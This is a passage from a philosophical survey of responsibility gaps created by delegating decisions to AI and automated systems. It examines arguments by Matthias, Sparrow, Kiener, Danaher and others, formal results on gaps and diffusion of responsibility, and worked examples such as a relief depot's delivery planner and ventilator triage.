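If that is right, the gap isn't new. Matthias also describes a Mars vehicle that doesn't learn and only follows radio commands from Earth, which take 20 minutes to arrive. If it falls into a hole during a sandstorm, neither the technician nor anyone else is responsible, so society bears the cost. According to Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, bureaucracies and companies were producing gaps in culpability before machines could learn. *Find the Gap* argues more generally that people routinely act with incomplete knowledge and control, so if that were enough to leave nobody responsible, we couldn't make sense of responsibility among human beings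 either. Demirtas (2025) considers the gap inevitable and harmless as well as old.

The problem is old, but it can still get worse. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worry that if the people who design and run these systems can regularly avoid blame, they will have less reason to make the systems safe, and victims will be less likely to get compensation. Königs thinks neither the effect on incentives nor Sparrow's argument about just war gives much cause for concern. He seems largely right about incentives, because if only careful people escape blame, anyone who hopes to escape it has a reason to be careful. But outsiders may be unable to tell who was careful, for instance because a company keeps its test results secret. Careless people can then escape blame too, by claiming that nobody could have foreseen the harm.

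### Whether anything is missing

Even if nobody is to blame for a harm, it doesn't follow that somebody should have been. Tigard argued in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) that such cases leave no gap in responsibility. As Danaher summarises the argument, there is no gap if we can trace responsibility for the harm to a person. If we can't, and the machine isn't a fitting target for blame either, then it is a mistake to demand that someone be blamed, so there is still no gap.

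We do reason like this about natural disasters. In one of Da Silva's examples, a storm destroys someone's home even though everyone took all reasonable steps to limit the damage. The owner may want someone to blame, but no one in the debate thinks there ought to be such a person.

The comparison with storms is less convincing when a machine has taken over a person's job. Da Silva discusses a proposal by Johannes Himmelreich for such cases. Roughly, there is a gap if something with only a minimal capacity to act does harm, nobody is responsible, and a person who had done the same thing would have been. Königs objects that the last condition is indeterminate, because a person might have done the same thing with or without an excuse. The dispatcher who let the truck pass the hamlet had an excuse, but she would have had none if her screen had been working. The objection is much weaker if we imagine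 a person in the machine's position with the same information.

Part of this dispute is about what "responsibility gap" means. Champagne, in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*, objects to Königs that a responsibility gap, like a calamity, makes no sense if it bothers nobody. Königs could accept this, and does allow for saying that there are no gaps, only harmless absences of blame. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) concludes that the current concept is defective and should be replaced by two more precise ones, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments".

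### Careless and careful testing

The disagreement is easier to judge by comparing two versions of a case. In both, one engineer built, tested and runs the depot's planner, so the blame can't be divided among several people. The planner leaves the hamlet off the day's route, and a patient at the clinic dies for lack of insulin.

In the first version, the planner has learned to treat a clinic that sends no stock report as one that needs nothing. A storm brings down the hamlet's phone mast, the reports stop, and the planner sends the truck elsewhere. The engineer had records of earlier phone failures but never tested the planner on them, which would have taken an afternoon. She didn't foresee this death and couldn't have stopped the truck that day, but she is still to blame, because she knew that patients depend on these deliveries and skipped an easy test that would have revealed the fault.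 There is therefore no culpability gap, however unpredictable the planner was. If nobody had told her that such tests were part of her job, there may have been a gap in active responsibility, and her employer would deserve some of the blame.

In the second version, the engineer runs that test and simulates hundreds of other failures. She also runs the planner alongside the dispatcher for three months, and the evidence suggests that every settlement would be safer with it. Later, two relief agencies merge their ordering systems without telling the depot. The clinic's order for insulin arrives with the same number as an order the depot filled a week earlier. The planner has learned that a repeated number nearly always means a duplicate, so it drops the order. If the engineer has done everything anyone could reasonably ask, nobody at the depot is to blame.

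Whether this leaves a responsibility gap depends on what a person would have done with the same order. If the number was the only information available, a careful dispatcher would also have dropped the order, and nobody would have blamed her. In that case, delegation has not removed blame from anyone, and the death is an accident, like the collapse of the bridge.

But suppose the nurse had added a note saying that the clinic was down to its last vials. The planner doesn't read notes, so it would still have dropped the order. A dispatcher who read the note and dropped the order anyway would have been to blame, so delegation has turned a culpable mistake into one that no one is to blame for. This gap in culpability is real, but it has little to do with machine learning, since a hand-written rule about duplicates would have had the same result.

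Even this gap disappears if someone at the depot could easily have read the notes, because then the engineer should have arranged for that. It remains only if reading them was impractical, for example because hundreds of orders arrive each night and the depot can't pay anyone to look at them. This gap is much smaller than the one Matthias described, and it isn't a strong reason to go back to the map and the telephone if the people in the hamlet are safer with the planner.

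Sparrow's point about grieving relatives applies to the depot, though his premise about war doesn't obviously apply, since the depot isn't trying to kill anyone. The patient's family can ask why the insulin never came. The engineer can tell them about the order numbers and change the planner, and the agency can pay compensation, even if no one was at fault. But the family would then have no one who deserves their anger, and blaming the engineer to give them someone would be the kind of injustice that Matthias wanted to avoid.

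## Responsibility spread over many people and systems

The family of the patient who died for lack of insulin may have nobody to blame, but they could question the engineer, the depot's manager, the two agencies that merged their ordering systems and the ministry that licensed the depot's agency. Each contributed a little and can blame the others. Perhaps the problem with delegation is that it spreads responsibility over so many people that each one's share is too small to matter.

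In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener thinks the real difficulty is that many people, including some who did nothing wrong, have to answer for the harm a learning machine does. Matthias had found nobody to blame for such harm.

### The lorry driver

Kiener's main example comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams. A lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. Williams used the case to describe "agent-regret", the sorrow of someone whose own action led to the death. Kiener uses it to argue that a person is answerable for a harm if two things are true:

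1. The person caused the harm or contributed to it.
2. The person had a duty to guard against harm of that kind.

Drivers have a duty to guard against collisions, so a driver who hits a child is answerable for it even if he took every reasonable precaution. Kiener calls this strict answerability, because it doesn't require fault. The driver can still escape blame by showing that he took care. But the child's parents are entitled to hear from him what happened, even if they already know the facts. His reply can be as short as saying that he did his best and it wasn't enough.

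Many philosophers disagree. Shoemaker, for example, holds that people are answerable only for what reflects their judgement, and the accident doesn't reflect the driver's. Kiener responds with an idea from John Gardner, who argued that a reason doesn't disappear when someone fails to act on it. If a father had good reason to take his children to the beach today and didn't, he now has a reason to do the next best thing, such as taking them tomorrow or at least apologising. Kiener argues that for the driver, the next best thing includes answering to the parents. If he dismissed the death as bad luck that had nothing to do with him, he would be disrespecting them.

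The cases differ, though, because the father didn't do what he had reason to do, while the driver, as Kiener grants, did everything his duty required. Kiener replies that the outcome was still the one the driver's precautions were meant to prevent. That is true, but the reason that persists then seems to be the reason not to kill a child rather than the duty to take care. Kiener offers strict answerability as the best explanation of how we judge such cases, not as something he has proved, and its support comes mostly from the judgement that it would be callous for the driver to shrug.

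### When software drives the lorry

Now suppose software drives the lorry. Engineers wrote the programs that steer it, testers simulated rare situations, regulators checked it against safety standards, and a user was supposed to stay alert. Kiener thinks they share a general duty to guard against accidents and have further duties that come with their jobs. Anyone among them who contributed to the child's death therefore has to answer for it.

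In a long chain, however, each person's contribution becomes very small. In one of Kiener's cases, Carol has written software that speeds a car up when the road looks clear, but it occasionally mistakes a gap in the fog for a clear road. Dan, the car's owner, has fitted tyres that save fuel but grip less well on wet surfaces. One foggy day the car speeds up, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused the crash. If we add a sensor supplier, a test team and a regulator, each contribution starts to look negligible.

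Kiener replies that answerability doesn't come in degrees. A small contribution may weaken the obligation to answer, or mean that the victims should turn to someone else first, but it doesn't remove the obligation. Kiener also cites Zimmerman's point that responsibility isn't like a pie, with smaller slices when more people share it. If two assassins each fire a fatal shot, neither can excuse himself by pointing to the other. If it takes both bullets to kill, each assassin's degree of responsibility may be higher or lower than in the first case, depending on one's theory of causation, but both still have to answer for the death.

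Responsibility for the crash needs a limit, because even the company that supplied electricity to Carol's office contributed to it. Kiener's duty requirement excludes that company, but it would exclude more people if it counted only the duties that come with particular jobs. If everyone who helps develop a car has a general duty to guard against accidents, a designer who chose a distracting colour for the dashboard may have to answer for a crash that had nothing to do with distraction. If only specific duties counted, the tester would answer for the tests and the regulator for the approval, and each could tell the family something the others couldn't.

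Critics can also object that people can be strictly answerable without being to blame, and Matthias and Sparrow were looking for someone to blame. Kiener replies that the absence of responsibility is a gap only where responsibility is needed, since nobody complains that no one is responsible for the movements of the planets. Kiener doubts that blame is also needed once people reliably answer for the harm they contribute to, though it may still be appropriate if their answers reveal that someone was at fault.

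If everyone involved answered for their part, that would expose the engineer who skipped an easy test on the depot's planner. But if everyone who built and launched the autonomous aircraft in Sparrow's example had taken due care, the relatives of the surrendering soldiers it bombed would hear honest accounts from all of them and still have no one to prosecute. Kiener shows that some responsibility remains in such cases, but not that it is the kind Sparrow thinks a just war requires.

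Kiener accepts that having many responsible people creates its own problem. Nobody has the time to hold dozens of people answerable, and picking out a few is arbitrary and unjust (the blame often falls on whoever was nearest the machine). One remedy is for somebody to take responsibility by declaring that she will answer for the system. Critics object that nobody can create responsibility just by announcing it. Kiener replies that the person was already answerable, along with many others, and her declaration only makes it fair to single her out. The depot's manager could make such a declaration before switching on the planner, but it would be worth much less from a junior employee who had no power to change anything.

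### A procedure with two people and a planner

Several papers from 2025 define these problems precisely enough to prove things about them. In *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, Jiang and Naumov (2025) study procedures in which people act in turn, each seeing what those before them have done. They call a person responsible for a bad outcome if, on her turn, she could have prevented it no matter what the people after her did. A procedure has a responsibility gap if it can end badly with no one responsible, and it allows diffusion of responsibility if it can end badly with two or more people responsible.

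Suppose a clinic is running out of insulin. The nurse can mark her order as urgent. The dispatcher at the depot sees whether she did and can then add his own mark. The planner follows a fixed rule when it decides whether to send the truck. The table compares a rule that requires only one mark with a rule that requires both.

| Nurse marks the order | Dispatcher marks the order | One mark is enough | Both marks are needed |
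|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Delivered | Delivered |
| Yes | No | Delivered | Missed; the dispatcher is responsible |
| No | Yes | Delivered | Missed; no one is responsible |
| No | No | Missed; both are responsible | Missed; no one is responsible |

If either of two people can send the truck to the clinic by marking the order, the truck misses the clinic only when neither marks it. Either could have prevented that, so responsibility is spread over both of them, and each may have left the marking to the other.

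If both marks are needed and the nurse doesn't add hers, the dispatcher isn't responsible because he can't change the outcome. The nurse isn't responsible either, because the dispatcher might have withheld his mark anyway. Jiang and Naumov find the same gap in responsibility in how many American states decide whether to grant clemency to a prisoner on death row. The clemency board and the governor must both agree to spare the prisoner, so if the board refuses, neither is responsible for the execution.

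The manager could remove both problems by having the planner follow the dispatcher's mark alone. In *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, Naumov and Tao (2025) proved that avoiding diffusion requires something like this. When people act in turn with full information, any procedure without diffusion is an "elected dictatorship", which means that however events unfold, there comes a point where one participant can settle the matter alone. With only two participants, one has that power from the start. In *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (2025), Naumov and Tao proved that a yes-or-no procedure with full information has no gaps if and only if it is an elected dictatorship.

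Both proofs require responsibility for good outcomes as well as bad ones. Jiang and Naumov count only bad outcomes, which makes gaps much easier to avoid. For example, the rule that one mark is enough has no gap under their definition, although it may leave nobody responsible for a delivery that arrives.

Avoiding both gaps and diffusion still leaves the decision to one person. Someone must be able to make sure that the insulin arrives, or a missed delivery would leave a gap. The first person in the order who can do this is responsible for the missed delivery if she doesn't. Nobody after her can be able to save the delivery, because then two people would be responsible if it were missed. Her choice therefore decides whether the insulin arrives.

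Having exactly one responsible person matters little in itself, so this is a weaker objection to shared decisions than it seems. Suppose the nurse and the dispatcher each forget to mark an urgent order one time in 20, independently of each other. The truck then misses one urgent delivery in 20 if only the dispatcher's mark counts, about one in 10 if both marks are needed, and one in 400 if either is enough. Even if each of them relied on the other and forgot one time in five, the truck would miss only one urgent delivery in 25 when either mark is enough, so patients would still be better off than if the dispatcher alone were responsible.

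The definition of responsibility is also thin. These papers attribute to Frankfurt the principle that people are responsible only if they could have done otherwise, but Frankfurt stated it to attack it, using the example of Black and Jones. The papers also treat this requirement as a sufficient condition, so anyone who could have prevented the outcome is responsible for it. Naumov and Tao add that, to be responsible, people who lack information must also have known which option would prevent the outcome, a condition that excuses a dispatcher whose screen showed full shelves.

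The definition is also too strict in one respect. If the planner loses one order in 10,000 at random, nobody can guarantee a delivery, so under the definition a nurse who ignores an empty shelf isn't responsible for what follows. Some earlier work avoids this by basing responsibility on whether a person took the most effective action available.

### Responsibility for the rules

When both marks are needed and the nurse doesn't add hers, no one is responsible for the missed delivery. She could have prevented this gap in responsibility by marking the order, because then either the insulin would have arrived or the dispatcher would have been responsible for its absence. That makes her responsible for the fact that no one is responsible, which Jiang and Naumov (2025) call second-order responsibility in *Higher-Order Responsibility*. Their everyday example is a conference submission that nobody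 reviews. A reviewer who was assigned the paper is responsible for the missing review, but if the chair never assigned it, the chair is responsible for the gap.

The idea extends to third and higher orders. Jiang and Naumov prove that if *n* people each act once, in turn, and the harm was avoidable, then someone is responsible at order *n* or lower. They present this as a way to hold individuals responsible rather than a whole group.

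The second-order analysis doesn't always keep responsibility individual. If we treat the manager's choice of rule as the first move, she could have chosen the rule that one mark is enough, which has no gap. She is therefore second-order responsible for the missed delivery, but so is the nurse, so responsibility is again spread over more than one person. The analysis is still useful because it includes the manager, who set up a procedure in which neither the nurse nor the dispatcher could ensure a delivery alone.

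Naumov and Tao discuss a dean who can either make an unpopular decision herself or pass it to a committee of three, which votes by paper ballot. No member can be sure of changing the result, so none of them is responsible for it. The dean is responsible whatever the committee decides, because she could have made the decision herself. The same reasoning applies to hospital managers who let software divide their budget. This supports Di Nucci's claim that delegating leaves the managers as responsible as before, but only in the sense that they could have prevented the result, which isn't enough to blame them for it.

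A manager may also find it hard to tell whether a procedure has a gap. If each person has two options, two people can make four combinations of choices and 30 people can make more than a billion. Jiang and Naumov show that checking for gaps or diffusion belongs to classes of problems that computer scientists believe are even harder than matching kidneys, so there is probably no shortcut that works for every procedure.

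### An impossibility theorem

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, argue that once AI agents are autonomous enough, no acceptable way of dividing responsibility may exist at all. They study "human-agent collectives", in which people and AI agents influence one another's actions, and they divide responsibility for each type of outcome into shares. They propose four axioms:

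- Attributability: only those whose actions affect the outcome get a share.
- Foreseeability: nobody's share is larger than the probability of the outcome, given what that person or system did and knew.
- Non-vacuity: at least one share reaches some minimum size.
- Completeness: the shares add up to 1.

The theorem concerns feedback loops that include both people and AI agents. At the depot, for example, a forecasting program might estimate demand, the planner might use the forecast to choose trips, and the dispatcher might correct the trips in ways that change the next forecast. Tibebu and Shemtaga score each AI agent from 0 to 1 on how often it acts in ways its supervisor would not approve, and on how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. They multiply each agent's two scores and call the smallest product in the loop *a*. Given some assumptions about how the agents behave, they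 derive that no member of the loop, human or machine, can foresee an outcome of the loop with a probability above 1 − *a*.

By the foreseeability axiom, no share can then exceed 1 − *a*, so the shares add up to at most *n*(1 − *a*). Attributability rules out giving the remainder to anyone outside the loop. Completeness requires a total of 1, which is impossible when

$$a > 1 - \frac{1}{n}.$$

For a loop of three, the threshold is about 0.67. If *a* is 0.72, each member can bear at most 28% of the responsibility, which leaves 16% over. One of Tibebu and Shemtaga's invented examples is a group of trading programs with a score of 0.621, just under the threshold. If the score rises to 0.7, 10% of the responsibility can't be assigned to anyone. They add that audits and oversight boards can fix this only if they make the agents less autonomous.

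The calculations are correct, but the axioms conflict even where there is no AI. If a man fires a rifle through a hedge beside a busy path, with a one in 50 chance of hitting someone, and kills a walker, the foreseeability axiom limits his share of responsibility to 2%. Nobody else was involved, so completeness requires him to bear all of it. Tibebu and Shemtaga say that an acceptable division always exists below their threshold, but this assumes that the members' probabilities add up to at least 1, which they usually don't when the harm was unlikely. Their simulations of 3,000 collectives don't help here because, as they acknowledge, these test only whether the model is consistent with itself.

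A defender of shared decisions therefore has to reject an axiom other than non-vacuity, which the proof doesn't use. Tibebu and Shemtaga point out that the impossibility disappears if attributability requires only that the group caused the outcome, as some traditions of collective responsibility would allow. Someone who agrees with Kiener would reject completeness, because if responsibility isn't a fixed quantity to be divided, the shares don't have to add up to a fixed total. Tibebu and Shemtaga reply that a lower total only moves the threshold, which rises to about 0.83 for a loop of three when the total is one half, but this doesn't address the objection that there is no total.

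The foreseeability axiom is the best one to reject. The knowledge condition for blame requires that a person could have foreseen the risk, but it doesn't limit her blame to the size of that risk. A dispatcher who carelessly ignores a one-in-50 chance that a patient will die isn't only one-fiftieth to blame for the death. And if Kiener is right about the lorry driver, people can be answerable for harms they couldn't have foreseen.

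Tibebu and Shemtaga's advice about loops, which doesn't depend on the theorem, is to prevent AI agents from adapting to a reviewer's responses while the same decision is still under way. A planner's actions are easier to predict, and to explain afterwards, if the planner and the dispatcher aren't adjusting to each other at the same time.

### Responsibility for what happens next

Another answer to diffusion is to ask what people must do now instead of dividing up blame for past harms. *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Buddeberg, 2026) takes this approach, drawing on the political philosopher Iris Marion Young's work on exploited factory workers. People whose actions sustain the exploitation can plead that they didn't know, were working for someone else, or had no power to change anything. Young concluded that assigning liability to individuals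 isn't enough, and that governments, producers, consumers and the workers themselves also share a forward-looking responsibility to change the system. The workers are included because they know the system well and have the strongest motive to change it. How much each must do depends on their position and power.

Buddeberg applies this to AI, including to the poorly paid people who label training data. Buddeberg also takes from the philosopher Karl-Otto Apel the idea that people are jointly responsible for discovering problems, discussing them with everyone affected, and making sure that someone takes on solving them.

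At the depot, the drivers know which roads flood, the nurses know which messages never get a reply, and the manager can have the planner changed. Each of them has a duty to use what they know, whether or not they have caused a death. The drivers' duty to report a flooded road doesn't shrink because the nurses have duties too, so this kind of responsibility isn't a fixed amount to be divided among them.

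But when everyone shares a duty, each person can leave it to somebody else, which is how diffusion causes harm. Buddeberg thinks that many people probably follow their own interests instead of justice, and that the companies behind AI have unprecedented power to resist change. Apel's demand that people assign the tasks is therefore the most useful part of the account, and it resembles the conference chair's duty to find a reviewer. If nobody at the depot reads the notes that nurses add to their orders, any driver or dispatcher can point this out, but only the manager can assign someone to read them.

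## The argument that some responsibility gaps are welcome

Danaher thinks a responsibility gap can be a good thing, while most others who write about these gaps treat them as at least a small loss. He argues that letting a machine make a tragic choice can spare people a burden that nobody should have to carry, as long as they don't then look for someone to hold responsible.

One of his main examples is the triage that many doctors faced early in the Covid-19 pandemic. Suppose a doctor has one free ventilator and two patients who will die without it, one aged 50 and the other 80.

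### What the choice leaves behind

Danaher defines a tragic choice as one where a person has two obligations but can't meet both, and neither outweighs the other. Some philosophers deny that such choices exist. One argument is that nobody has a duty to do the impossible, so the doctor never had a duty to save both patients. Another is that she should save whoever stands to gain more years of healthy life, and that once she knows who that is, she has no remaining duty to the other patient.

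Danaher answers with a comparison from Bernard Williams, who thought moral conflicts were like conflicts of desire rather than conflicts of belief. If a man believes he married on a Friday, and a calendar shows that the date was a Saturday, he drops the belief. But if he wants to spend the summer in both Aruba and New York, and chooses Aruba, he may go on wishing he had seen New York. In the same way, the doctor may be right to save the younger patient and still feel that she has failed the older one. Philosophers call what is left over a moral remainder. Lisa Tessman expects remainders to be common because values such as freedom and equality don't reduce to a single scale, and because people aren't interchangeable, so helping one person doesn't discharge a duty to another.

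*Why Unavoidable Moral Wrongdoing Is Impossible* (Lane, 2025) disputes this. Even if Lane is right, Danaher's first premise could still hold, because the doctor may have done nothing wrong and still owe the older patient something, such as an honest explanation and good care while he is dying. But that creates a problem for Danaher's conclusion. If part of the patient's claim remains after the choice, a person has to meet it because the machine can't.

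Danaher falls back on the claim that it may be enough for choices to seem tragic to the people who make them. That would explain why those people feel burdened, but it is a weaker reason to think blaming them is unfair, since a choice can seem tragic to someone who has overlooked the right answer.

### Three ways of coping, and a cheaper one

According to Danaher, people cope with tragic choices in three ways. One, which he calls illusionism, is to persuade themselves that there was no real conflict. The doctor might tell herself that the protocol left her nothing to decide. This lets her get on with her work, but she is deceiving herself, and the illusion may not last.

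They may also delegate the choice, as Raz's two farmers did when they went to an arbitrator. The delegate may be better placed to decide, but may also carry the burden instead. Danaher's example is the people Facebook employs to review violent and abusive posts, who suffer from seeing them so that everyone else doesn't have to.

People may instead accept the choice as their own, which Danaher calls responsibilisation. This develops their moral character but exposes them to guilt and possibly undeserved blame. Danaher cites Elish's term "moral crumple zone" to describe how the human user of an automated driving system can take the blame for a crash despite having had no say in the system's design.

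His case for machines builds on these costs:

1. Whoever makes a tragic choice bears a burden of guilt and blame, and delegating the choice to another person only moves the burden.
2. A machine can make the choice without suffering from it.
3. People escape the burden only if they don't then trace responsibility for the choice back to themselves or each other.
4. So there is some reason to let machines make tragic choices and to leave the resulting gap open.

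The gap he has in mind is mainly forward-looking. The doctor has to be able to think that choosing between the two patients was never her job, and it isn't enough that nobody blames her afterwards.

Danaher limits the argument to tragic choices and reliable systems. He also requires that the systems engage with the competing moral claims and that people not delegate so often that they lose the habit of moral judgement. The argument wouldn't apply to machines if they came to suffer from making such choices. Within these limits, people are still responsible for picking the system, checking that it works and deciding how much to delegate to it, so the gap covers at most the choice between the two patients.

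### Where the relief comes from

Rebecca Crootof, a legal scholar who has argued for closing accountability gaps, praised Danaher's paper in a 2022 Jotwell review. She thinks the point about Facebook's moderators also applies to drone operators and to people who review police body camera footage. But these examples support Danaher's second premise much better than his third. Moderators suffer largely because of what they have to see. Software that viewed it for them would spare them even if the company remained fully responsible for every post, so the relief doesn't require a responsibility gap.

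The doctor's burden is closer to what Danaher needs, because it comes from having chosen, but a machine might not remove it. In *Beyond Moral Regret*, Tuvida (2026) considers a similar case, in which a doctor must decide who gets the last intensive care bed, and finds each of Danaher's three ways of coping inadequate by itself. Tuvida cites research suggesting that people regret a choice more when they have deliberated more, which favours taking the choice away from them, but also research suggesting that being forced into a choice increases regret. Having software choose is different from either, so we can't infer from these findings how the doctor would feel when the ventilator went to the other patient.

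Tuvida also objects that delegation pushes responsibility down the hierarchy. Delegating to software could do this very directly, since a nurse who had no part in the decision may have to explain it to the 80-year-old. Tuvida, drawing on the philosopher Emmanuel Levinas, proposes that doctors should do more than duty requires for the patient they can't save, for instance by making sure that he doesn't die alone. Tuvida acknowledges that many health workers already did this during the pandemic. It may not make them feel much better, but it gives the patient some of what he is still owed.

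### Drawing lots

Danaher draws on Perry and Zarsky's work on lotteries in the law for the objection that, if the aim is to leave the choice to something that can't suffer, a coin would do. Perry and Zarsky argue that institutions have often relied on chance, and often should, when competing claims seem equally weighty and time and resources are short. For example, three sailors on a raft that can hold only two can draw lots so that nobody has to judge whose life is worth more.

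Danaher agrees that lotteries are sometimes best, but says that in other cases we want something to weigh the reasons, especially when there are too many for a person to consider. In the ventilator case, for example, suppose that one patient in each of 100 pairs has a 60% chance of surviving on the ventilator and the other has a 20% chance. Tossing a coin each time would save about 40 people, while always choosing the patient with the better chance would save about 60.

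But if the better chance decides who gets treated, one claim does outweigh the other, and the choice is no longer tragic by Danaher's definition. He could drop that part of the definition and agree with Williams that the losing patient's claim still leaves a moral remainder. The choice would still have a better and a worse answer, though, and software that kept picking the worse one would cause avoidable deaths. Somebody therefore ought to answer for how well a machine chooses in the cases where it can do better than a coin toss. Where the claims are balanced, a coin is cheaper, and the families can watch the toss. A hospital could use software to estimate the patients' chances and draw lots when the estimates are close.

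In *Casting Lots*, a paper about allocating property, Filler and Brown (2005) object that lotteries often ignore need and merit, much as the hungrier villagers could object to the relief depot's lottery. They add that a lottery hides the non-random decisions made before it. At the hospital, people decided which patients were eligible for the ventilator and how many ventilators to buy.

### Who gets to call a choice tragic

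People sometimes want to hide those earlier decisions. *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, by Rubel, Castro and Pham, describes a wrong it calls agency laundering, in which someone obscures their own responsibility by having a technology or process act for them, and so forestalls demands to explain themselves. One example is Facebook, whose automated system had helped advertisers target anti-Semitic ads. As Danaher retells it, the company promised to change its practices but denied responsibility for what had happened, citing the system's complexity. Rubel and colleagues reply that Facebook controlled the system and profited from it, partly by not having to pay people to approve the ads.

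Danaher's main answer is that nobody ought to bear responsibility for the outcome of a tragic choice, so there is no responsibility to launder. He accepts that people could falsely claim their choice was tragic. To prevent this, he wants them to discuss openly, before they delegate, whether the choice is tragic and whether delegation is worth the loss of agency.

Danaher doesn't say who should decide whether a choice is tragic, and institutions have an interest in the answer. Suppose a hospital's board bought 20 ventilators when its planners had asked for 30, and spent the savings on new offices. One winter, 26 patients need a ventilator at once. The doctor at the bedside faces a tragic choice, but the board could have avoided the shortage. If software picks the six patients who go without, and everyone agrees that no one should be held responsible, the board benefits more than the doctor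 does. Danaher also thinks that many decisions about scarce public resources are tragic. Almost any budget leaves real claims unmet, so many officials could use the same excuse.

People may well be tempted to delegate decisions to avoid responsibility. *Hiding Behind Machines* (2021) cites earlier research in which people could sometimes shift responsibility this way, and the chance to do so was a powerful motive for delegating.

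Firing squads suggest a better version of Danaher's proposal. Some have given one soldier a blank round, so that each could believe he might not have killed anyone. *AI and the responsibility gap*, a reader's letter in The Irish Times (2023), describes the firing squad as a low-tech responsibility gap with a positive effect. But the blank relieves only the soldiers, not the person who ordered the shooting. In the same way, the hospital could relieve the doctor, who didn't cause the shortage or write the rules, while the board remained answerable for both. That would keep much of the benefit Danaher wants, but it would hardly be a responsibility gap, because the people with the most control would still be responsible.

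### When software makes the conflict visible

Software may also make tragic choices harder to ignore, because a programmer often has to write down how much each competing demand counts, which an official can leave unstated when balancing them.

Danaher's example is COMPAS, a program that several American states used to score how likely defendants and prisoners were to reoffend. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica reported that it produced more false alarms for black people than for white people. In the debate that followed, researchers showed that several reasonable tests of fairness can't all be met at once.

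As a simplified example, suppose there are two groups of 100 people each, and a program flags some of them as high risk. In both groups, it flags 80% of those who will reoffend, and 80% of the people it flags do reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| Of these, flagged | 40 | 16 |
| Will not reoffend | 50 | 80 |
| Of these, flagged by mistake | 10 | 4 |
| Share flagged by mistake | 20% | 5% |

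The program catches the same share of reoffenders in both groups, and its flags are equally likely to be correct in both. Yet people who won't reoffend are four times as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B. Flagging 12 more such people in group B would equalise those rates, but only half the flags there would then be correct. Unless the groups reoffend at the same rate or the predictions are perfect, no useful score can treat the groups equally on all three measures. Whoever sets up the program has to decide which group to treat unfairly on one of them.

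Jon Kleinberg and colleagues welcome the way software exposes trade-offs that human decision-makers keep hidden, including discriminatory ones. Danaher concedes that machines can expose trade-offs and so increase the burden of choosing. But he argues that designers can also build systems that combine many considerations without showing how much weight each one gets. He thinks this opacity can be a merit in tragic choices.

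Opacity doesn't seem to benefit the people who lose out. The older patient's family couldn't tell whether the software had used his chance of survival or his postcode. Sarah Meredith discovered how the UK's liver score treated younger patients only because someone had built a calculator that showed it. Opacity would also make it harder for the hospital to check that the system takes account of the competing claims, which Danaher requires, although the hospital could still compare how different groups of patients fared. The doctor doesn't need an opaque system either. She would be just as free of the choice if the hospital published its rule and had someone away from the bedside apply it.

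### What the losers are owed

Danaher suggests that when a delegated choice causes serious harm that nobody expected, a social insurance fund could compensate the victims without making any individual liable. That would help a family that has lost an income and spare them a lawsuit. But a fund pays for a loss without establishing whether anybody did wrong. If the triage was fair, the family may not have been wronged. If the software ignored half the patient's medical record, they would want the hospital to admit the error and fix it. Eggert (2023), in *Autonomised harming*, raises the related difficulty of weighing the harm that autonomous systems could prevent against the intrinsic value of rectificatory justice, which is roughly the value of having wrongs put right. A fund financed by people who had nothing to do with the wrong provides at best part of that justice.

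Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby (2023), in *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI*, accept that such gaps exist but want people to fill them. In their example, a radiologist suspects that a tumour is malignant, but a more accurate AI system classifies it as benign. He has been wrong before when he disagreed with the system, so he defers to it and doesn't recommend a biopsy, and the patient dies of cancer. This isn't a tragic choice in Danaher's sense, because there was a right answer and the radiologist had suspected it.

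Lang and colleagues don't think the radiologist is to blame, but they propose that everyone involved voluntarily take on a share of the responsibility. The radiologist and the hospital would explain what happened, apologise and perhaps help with the family's losses, while the developers would try to anticipate errors and stop them from recurring. Lang and colleagues borrow the term "forced supererogation" for this, meaning that taking responsibility would be admirable and refusing would be wrong, but nobody would deserve blame for refusing. One reason they give for the proposal is that everyone involved knowingly chose to make or use a tool whose mistakes they couldn't predict.

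Sharing responsibility is a good answer to Danaher's fear of scapegoats, but it can't supply knowledge that nobody has. If the system is opaque, the radiologist may promise an explanation and still be unable to say why it classified the tumour as benign. He can explain why he trusted the system over his own judgement, and the hospital can explain why it bought the system. The family might reasonably find these explanations more useful than an apology for a mistake he didn't make.

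### Sparing people from doing wrong

*The value of responsibility gaps in algorithmic decision-making* (Munch, Mainz and Bjerring, 2023) defends some gaps without relying on tragic choices. In its example, a government can have either officials or software decide who qualifies for a new benefit. Both make the same number and kinds of mistakes, and some of these deny people money they are owed. When an official makes such a mistake, the applicant loses out and the official is also responsible for a wrong. Being responsible may be bad for the official because she feels guilty or loses her job. Following the philosopher Victor Tadros, Munch and colleagues think it is also bad for her in itself.

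To support this, they describe a parent who learns that her daughter Anna and another person, Dora, have been badly hurt in a fight that one of them started. Even if nobody will ever find out who started it, the parent has reason to hope that it wasn't Anna. That seems right, but starting a fight shows a willingness to hurt someone, unlike misreading a benefits form, so the example is little help in judging officials who make honest mistakes.

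In another example, two racist recruiters reject black applicants. One enjoys it and the other no longer cares. Danaher's argument gives no reason to replace them, because neither feels any burden. Munch and colleagues can say that both men's lives would go better if software did the job. But the much stronger reason to replace them is what they do to the applicants, and that reason doesn't depend on responsibility gaps.

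Munch and colleagues also consider the objection that automation stops people from being responsible for good decisions. They reply that avoiding wrongdoing may matter more than doing right, and that automation can be better even if the two matter equally. Suppose being responsible for a right decision is worth 10 points and being responsible for a wrong one is worth −10. Officials who are right only 40% of the time score −2 on average, while software scores 0 because nobody is responsible for what it does. But few governments would keep such officials. Officials who are right 95% of the time average +9, and software would be better than them only if being responsible for a wrong decision were more than 19 times as bad as being responsible for a right one is good.

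It is also odd that the official benefits by escaping responsibility, while the applicant who went without the money has nobody to hold responsible. Munch and colleagues claim only to have found one reason in favour of such gaps, which other reasons may outweigh. They accept, for example, that doctors could find it paternalistic if someone took decisions away from them for their own good. At most, their reason could justify choosing a system with such a gap over one without it that serves applicants equally well.

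### Doubts about blame itself

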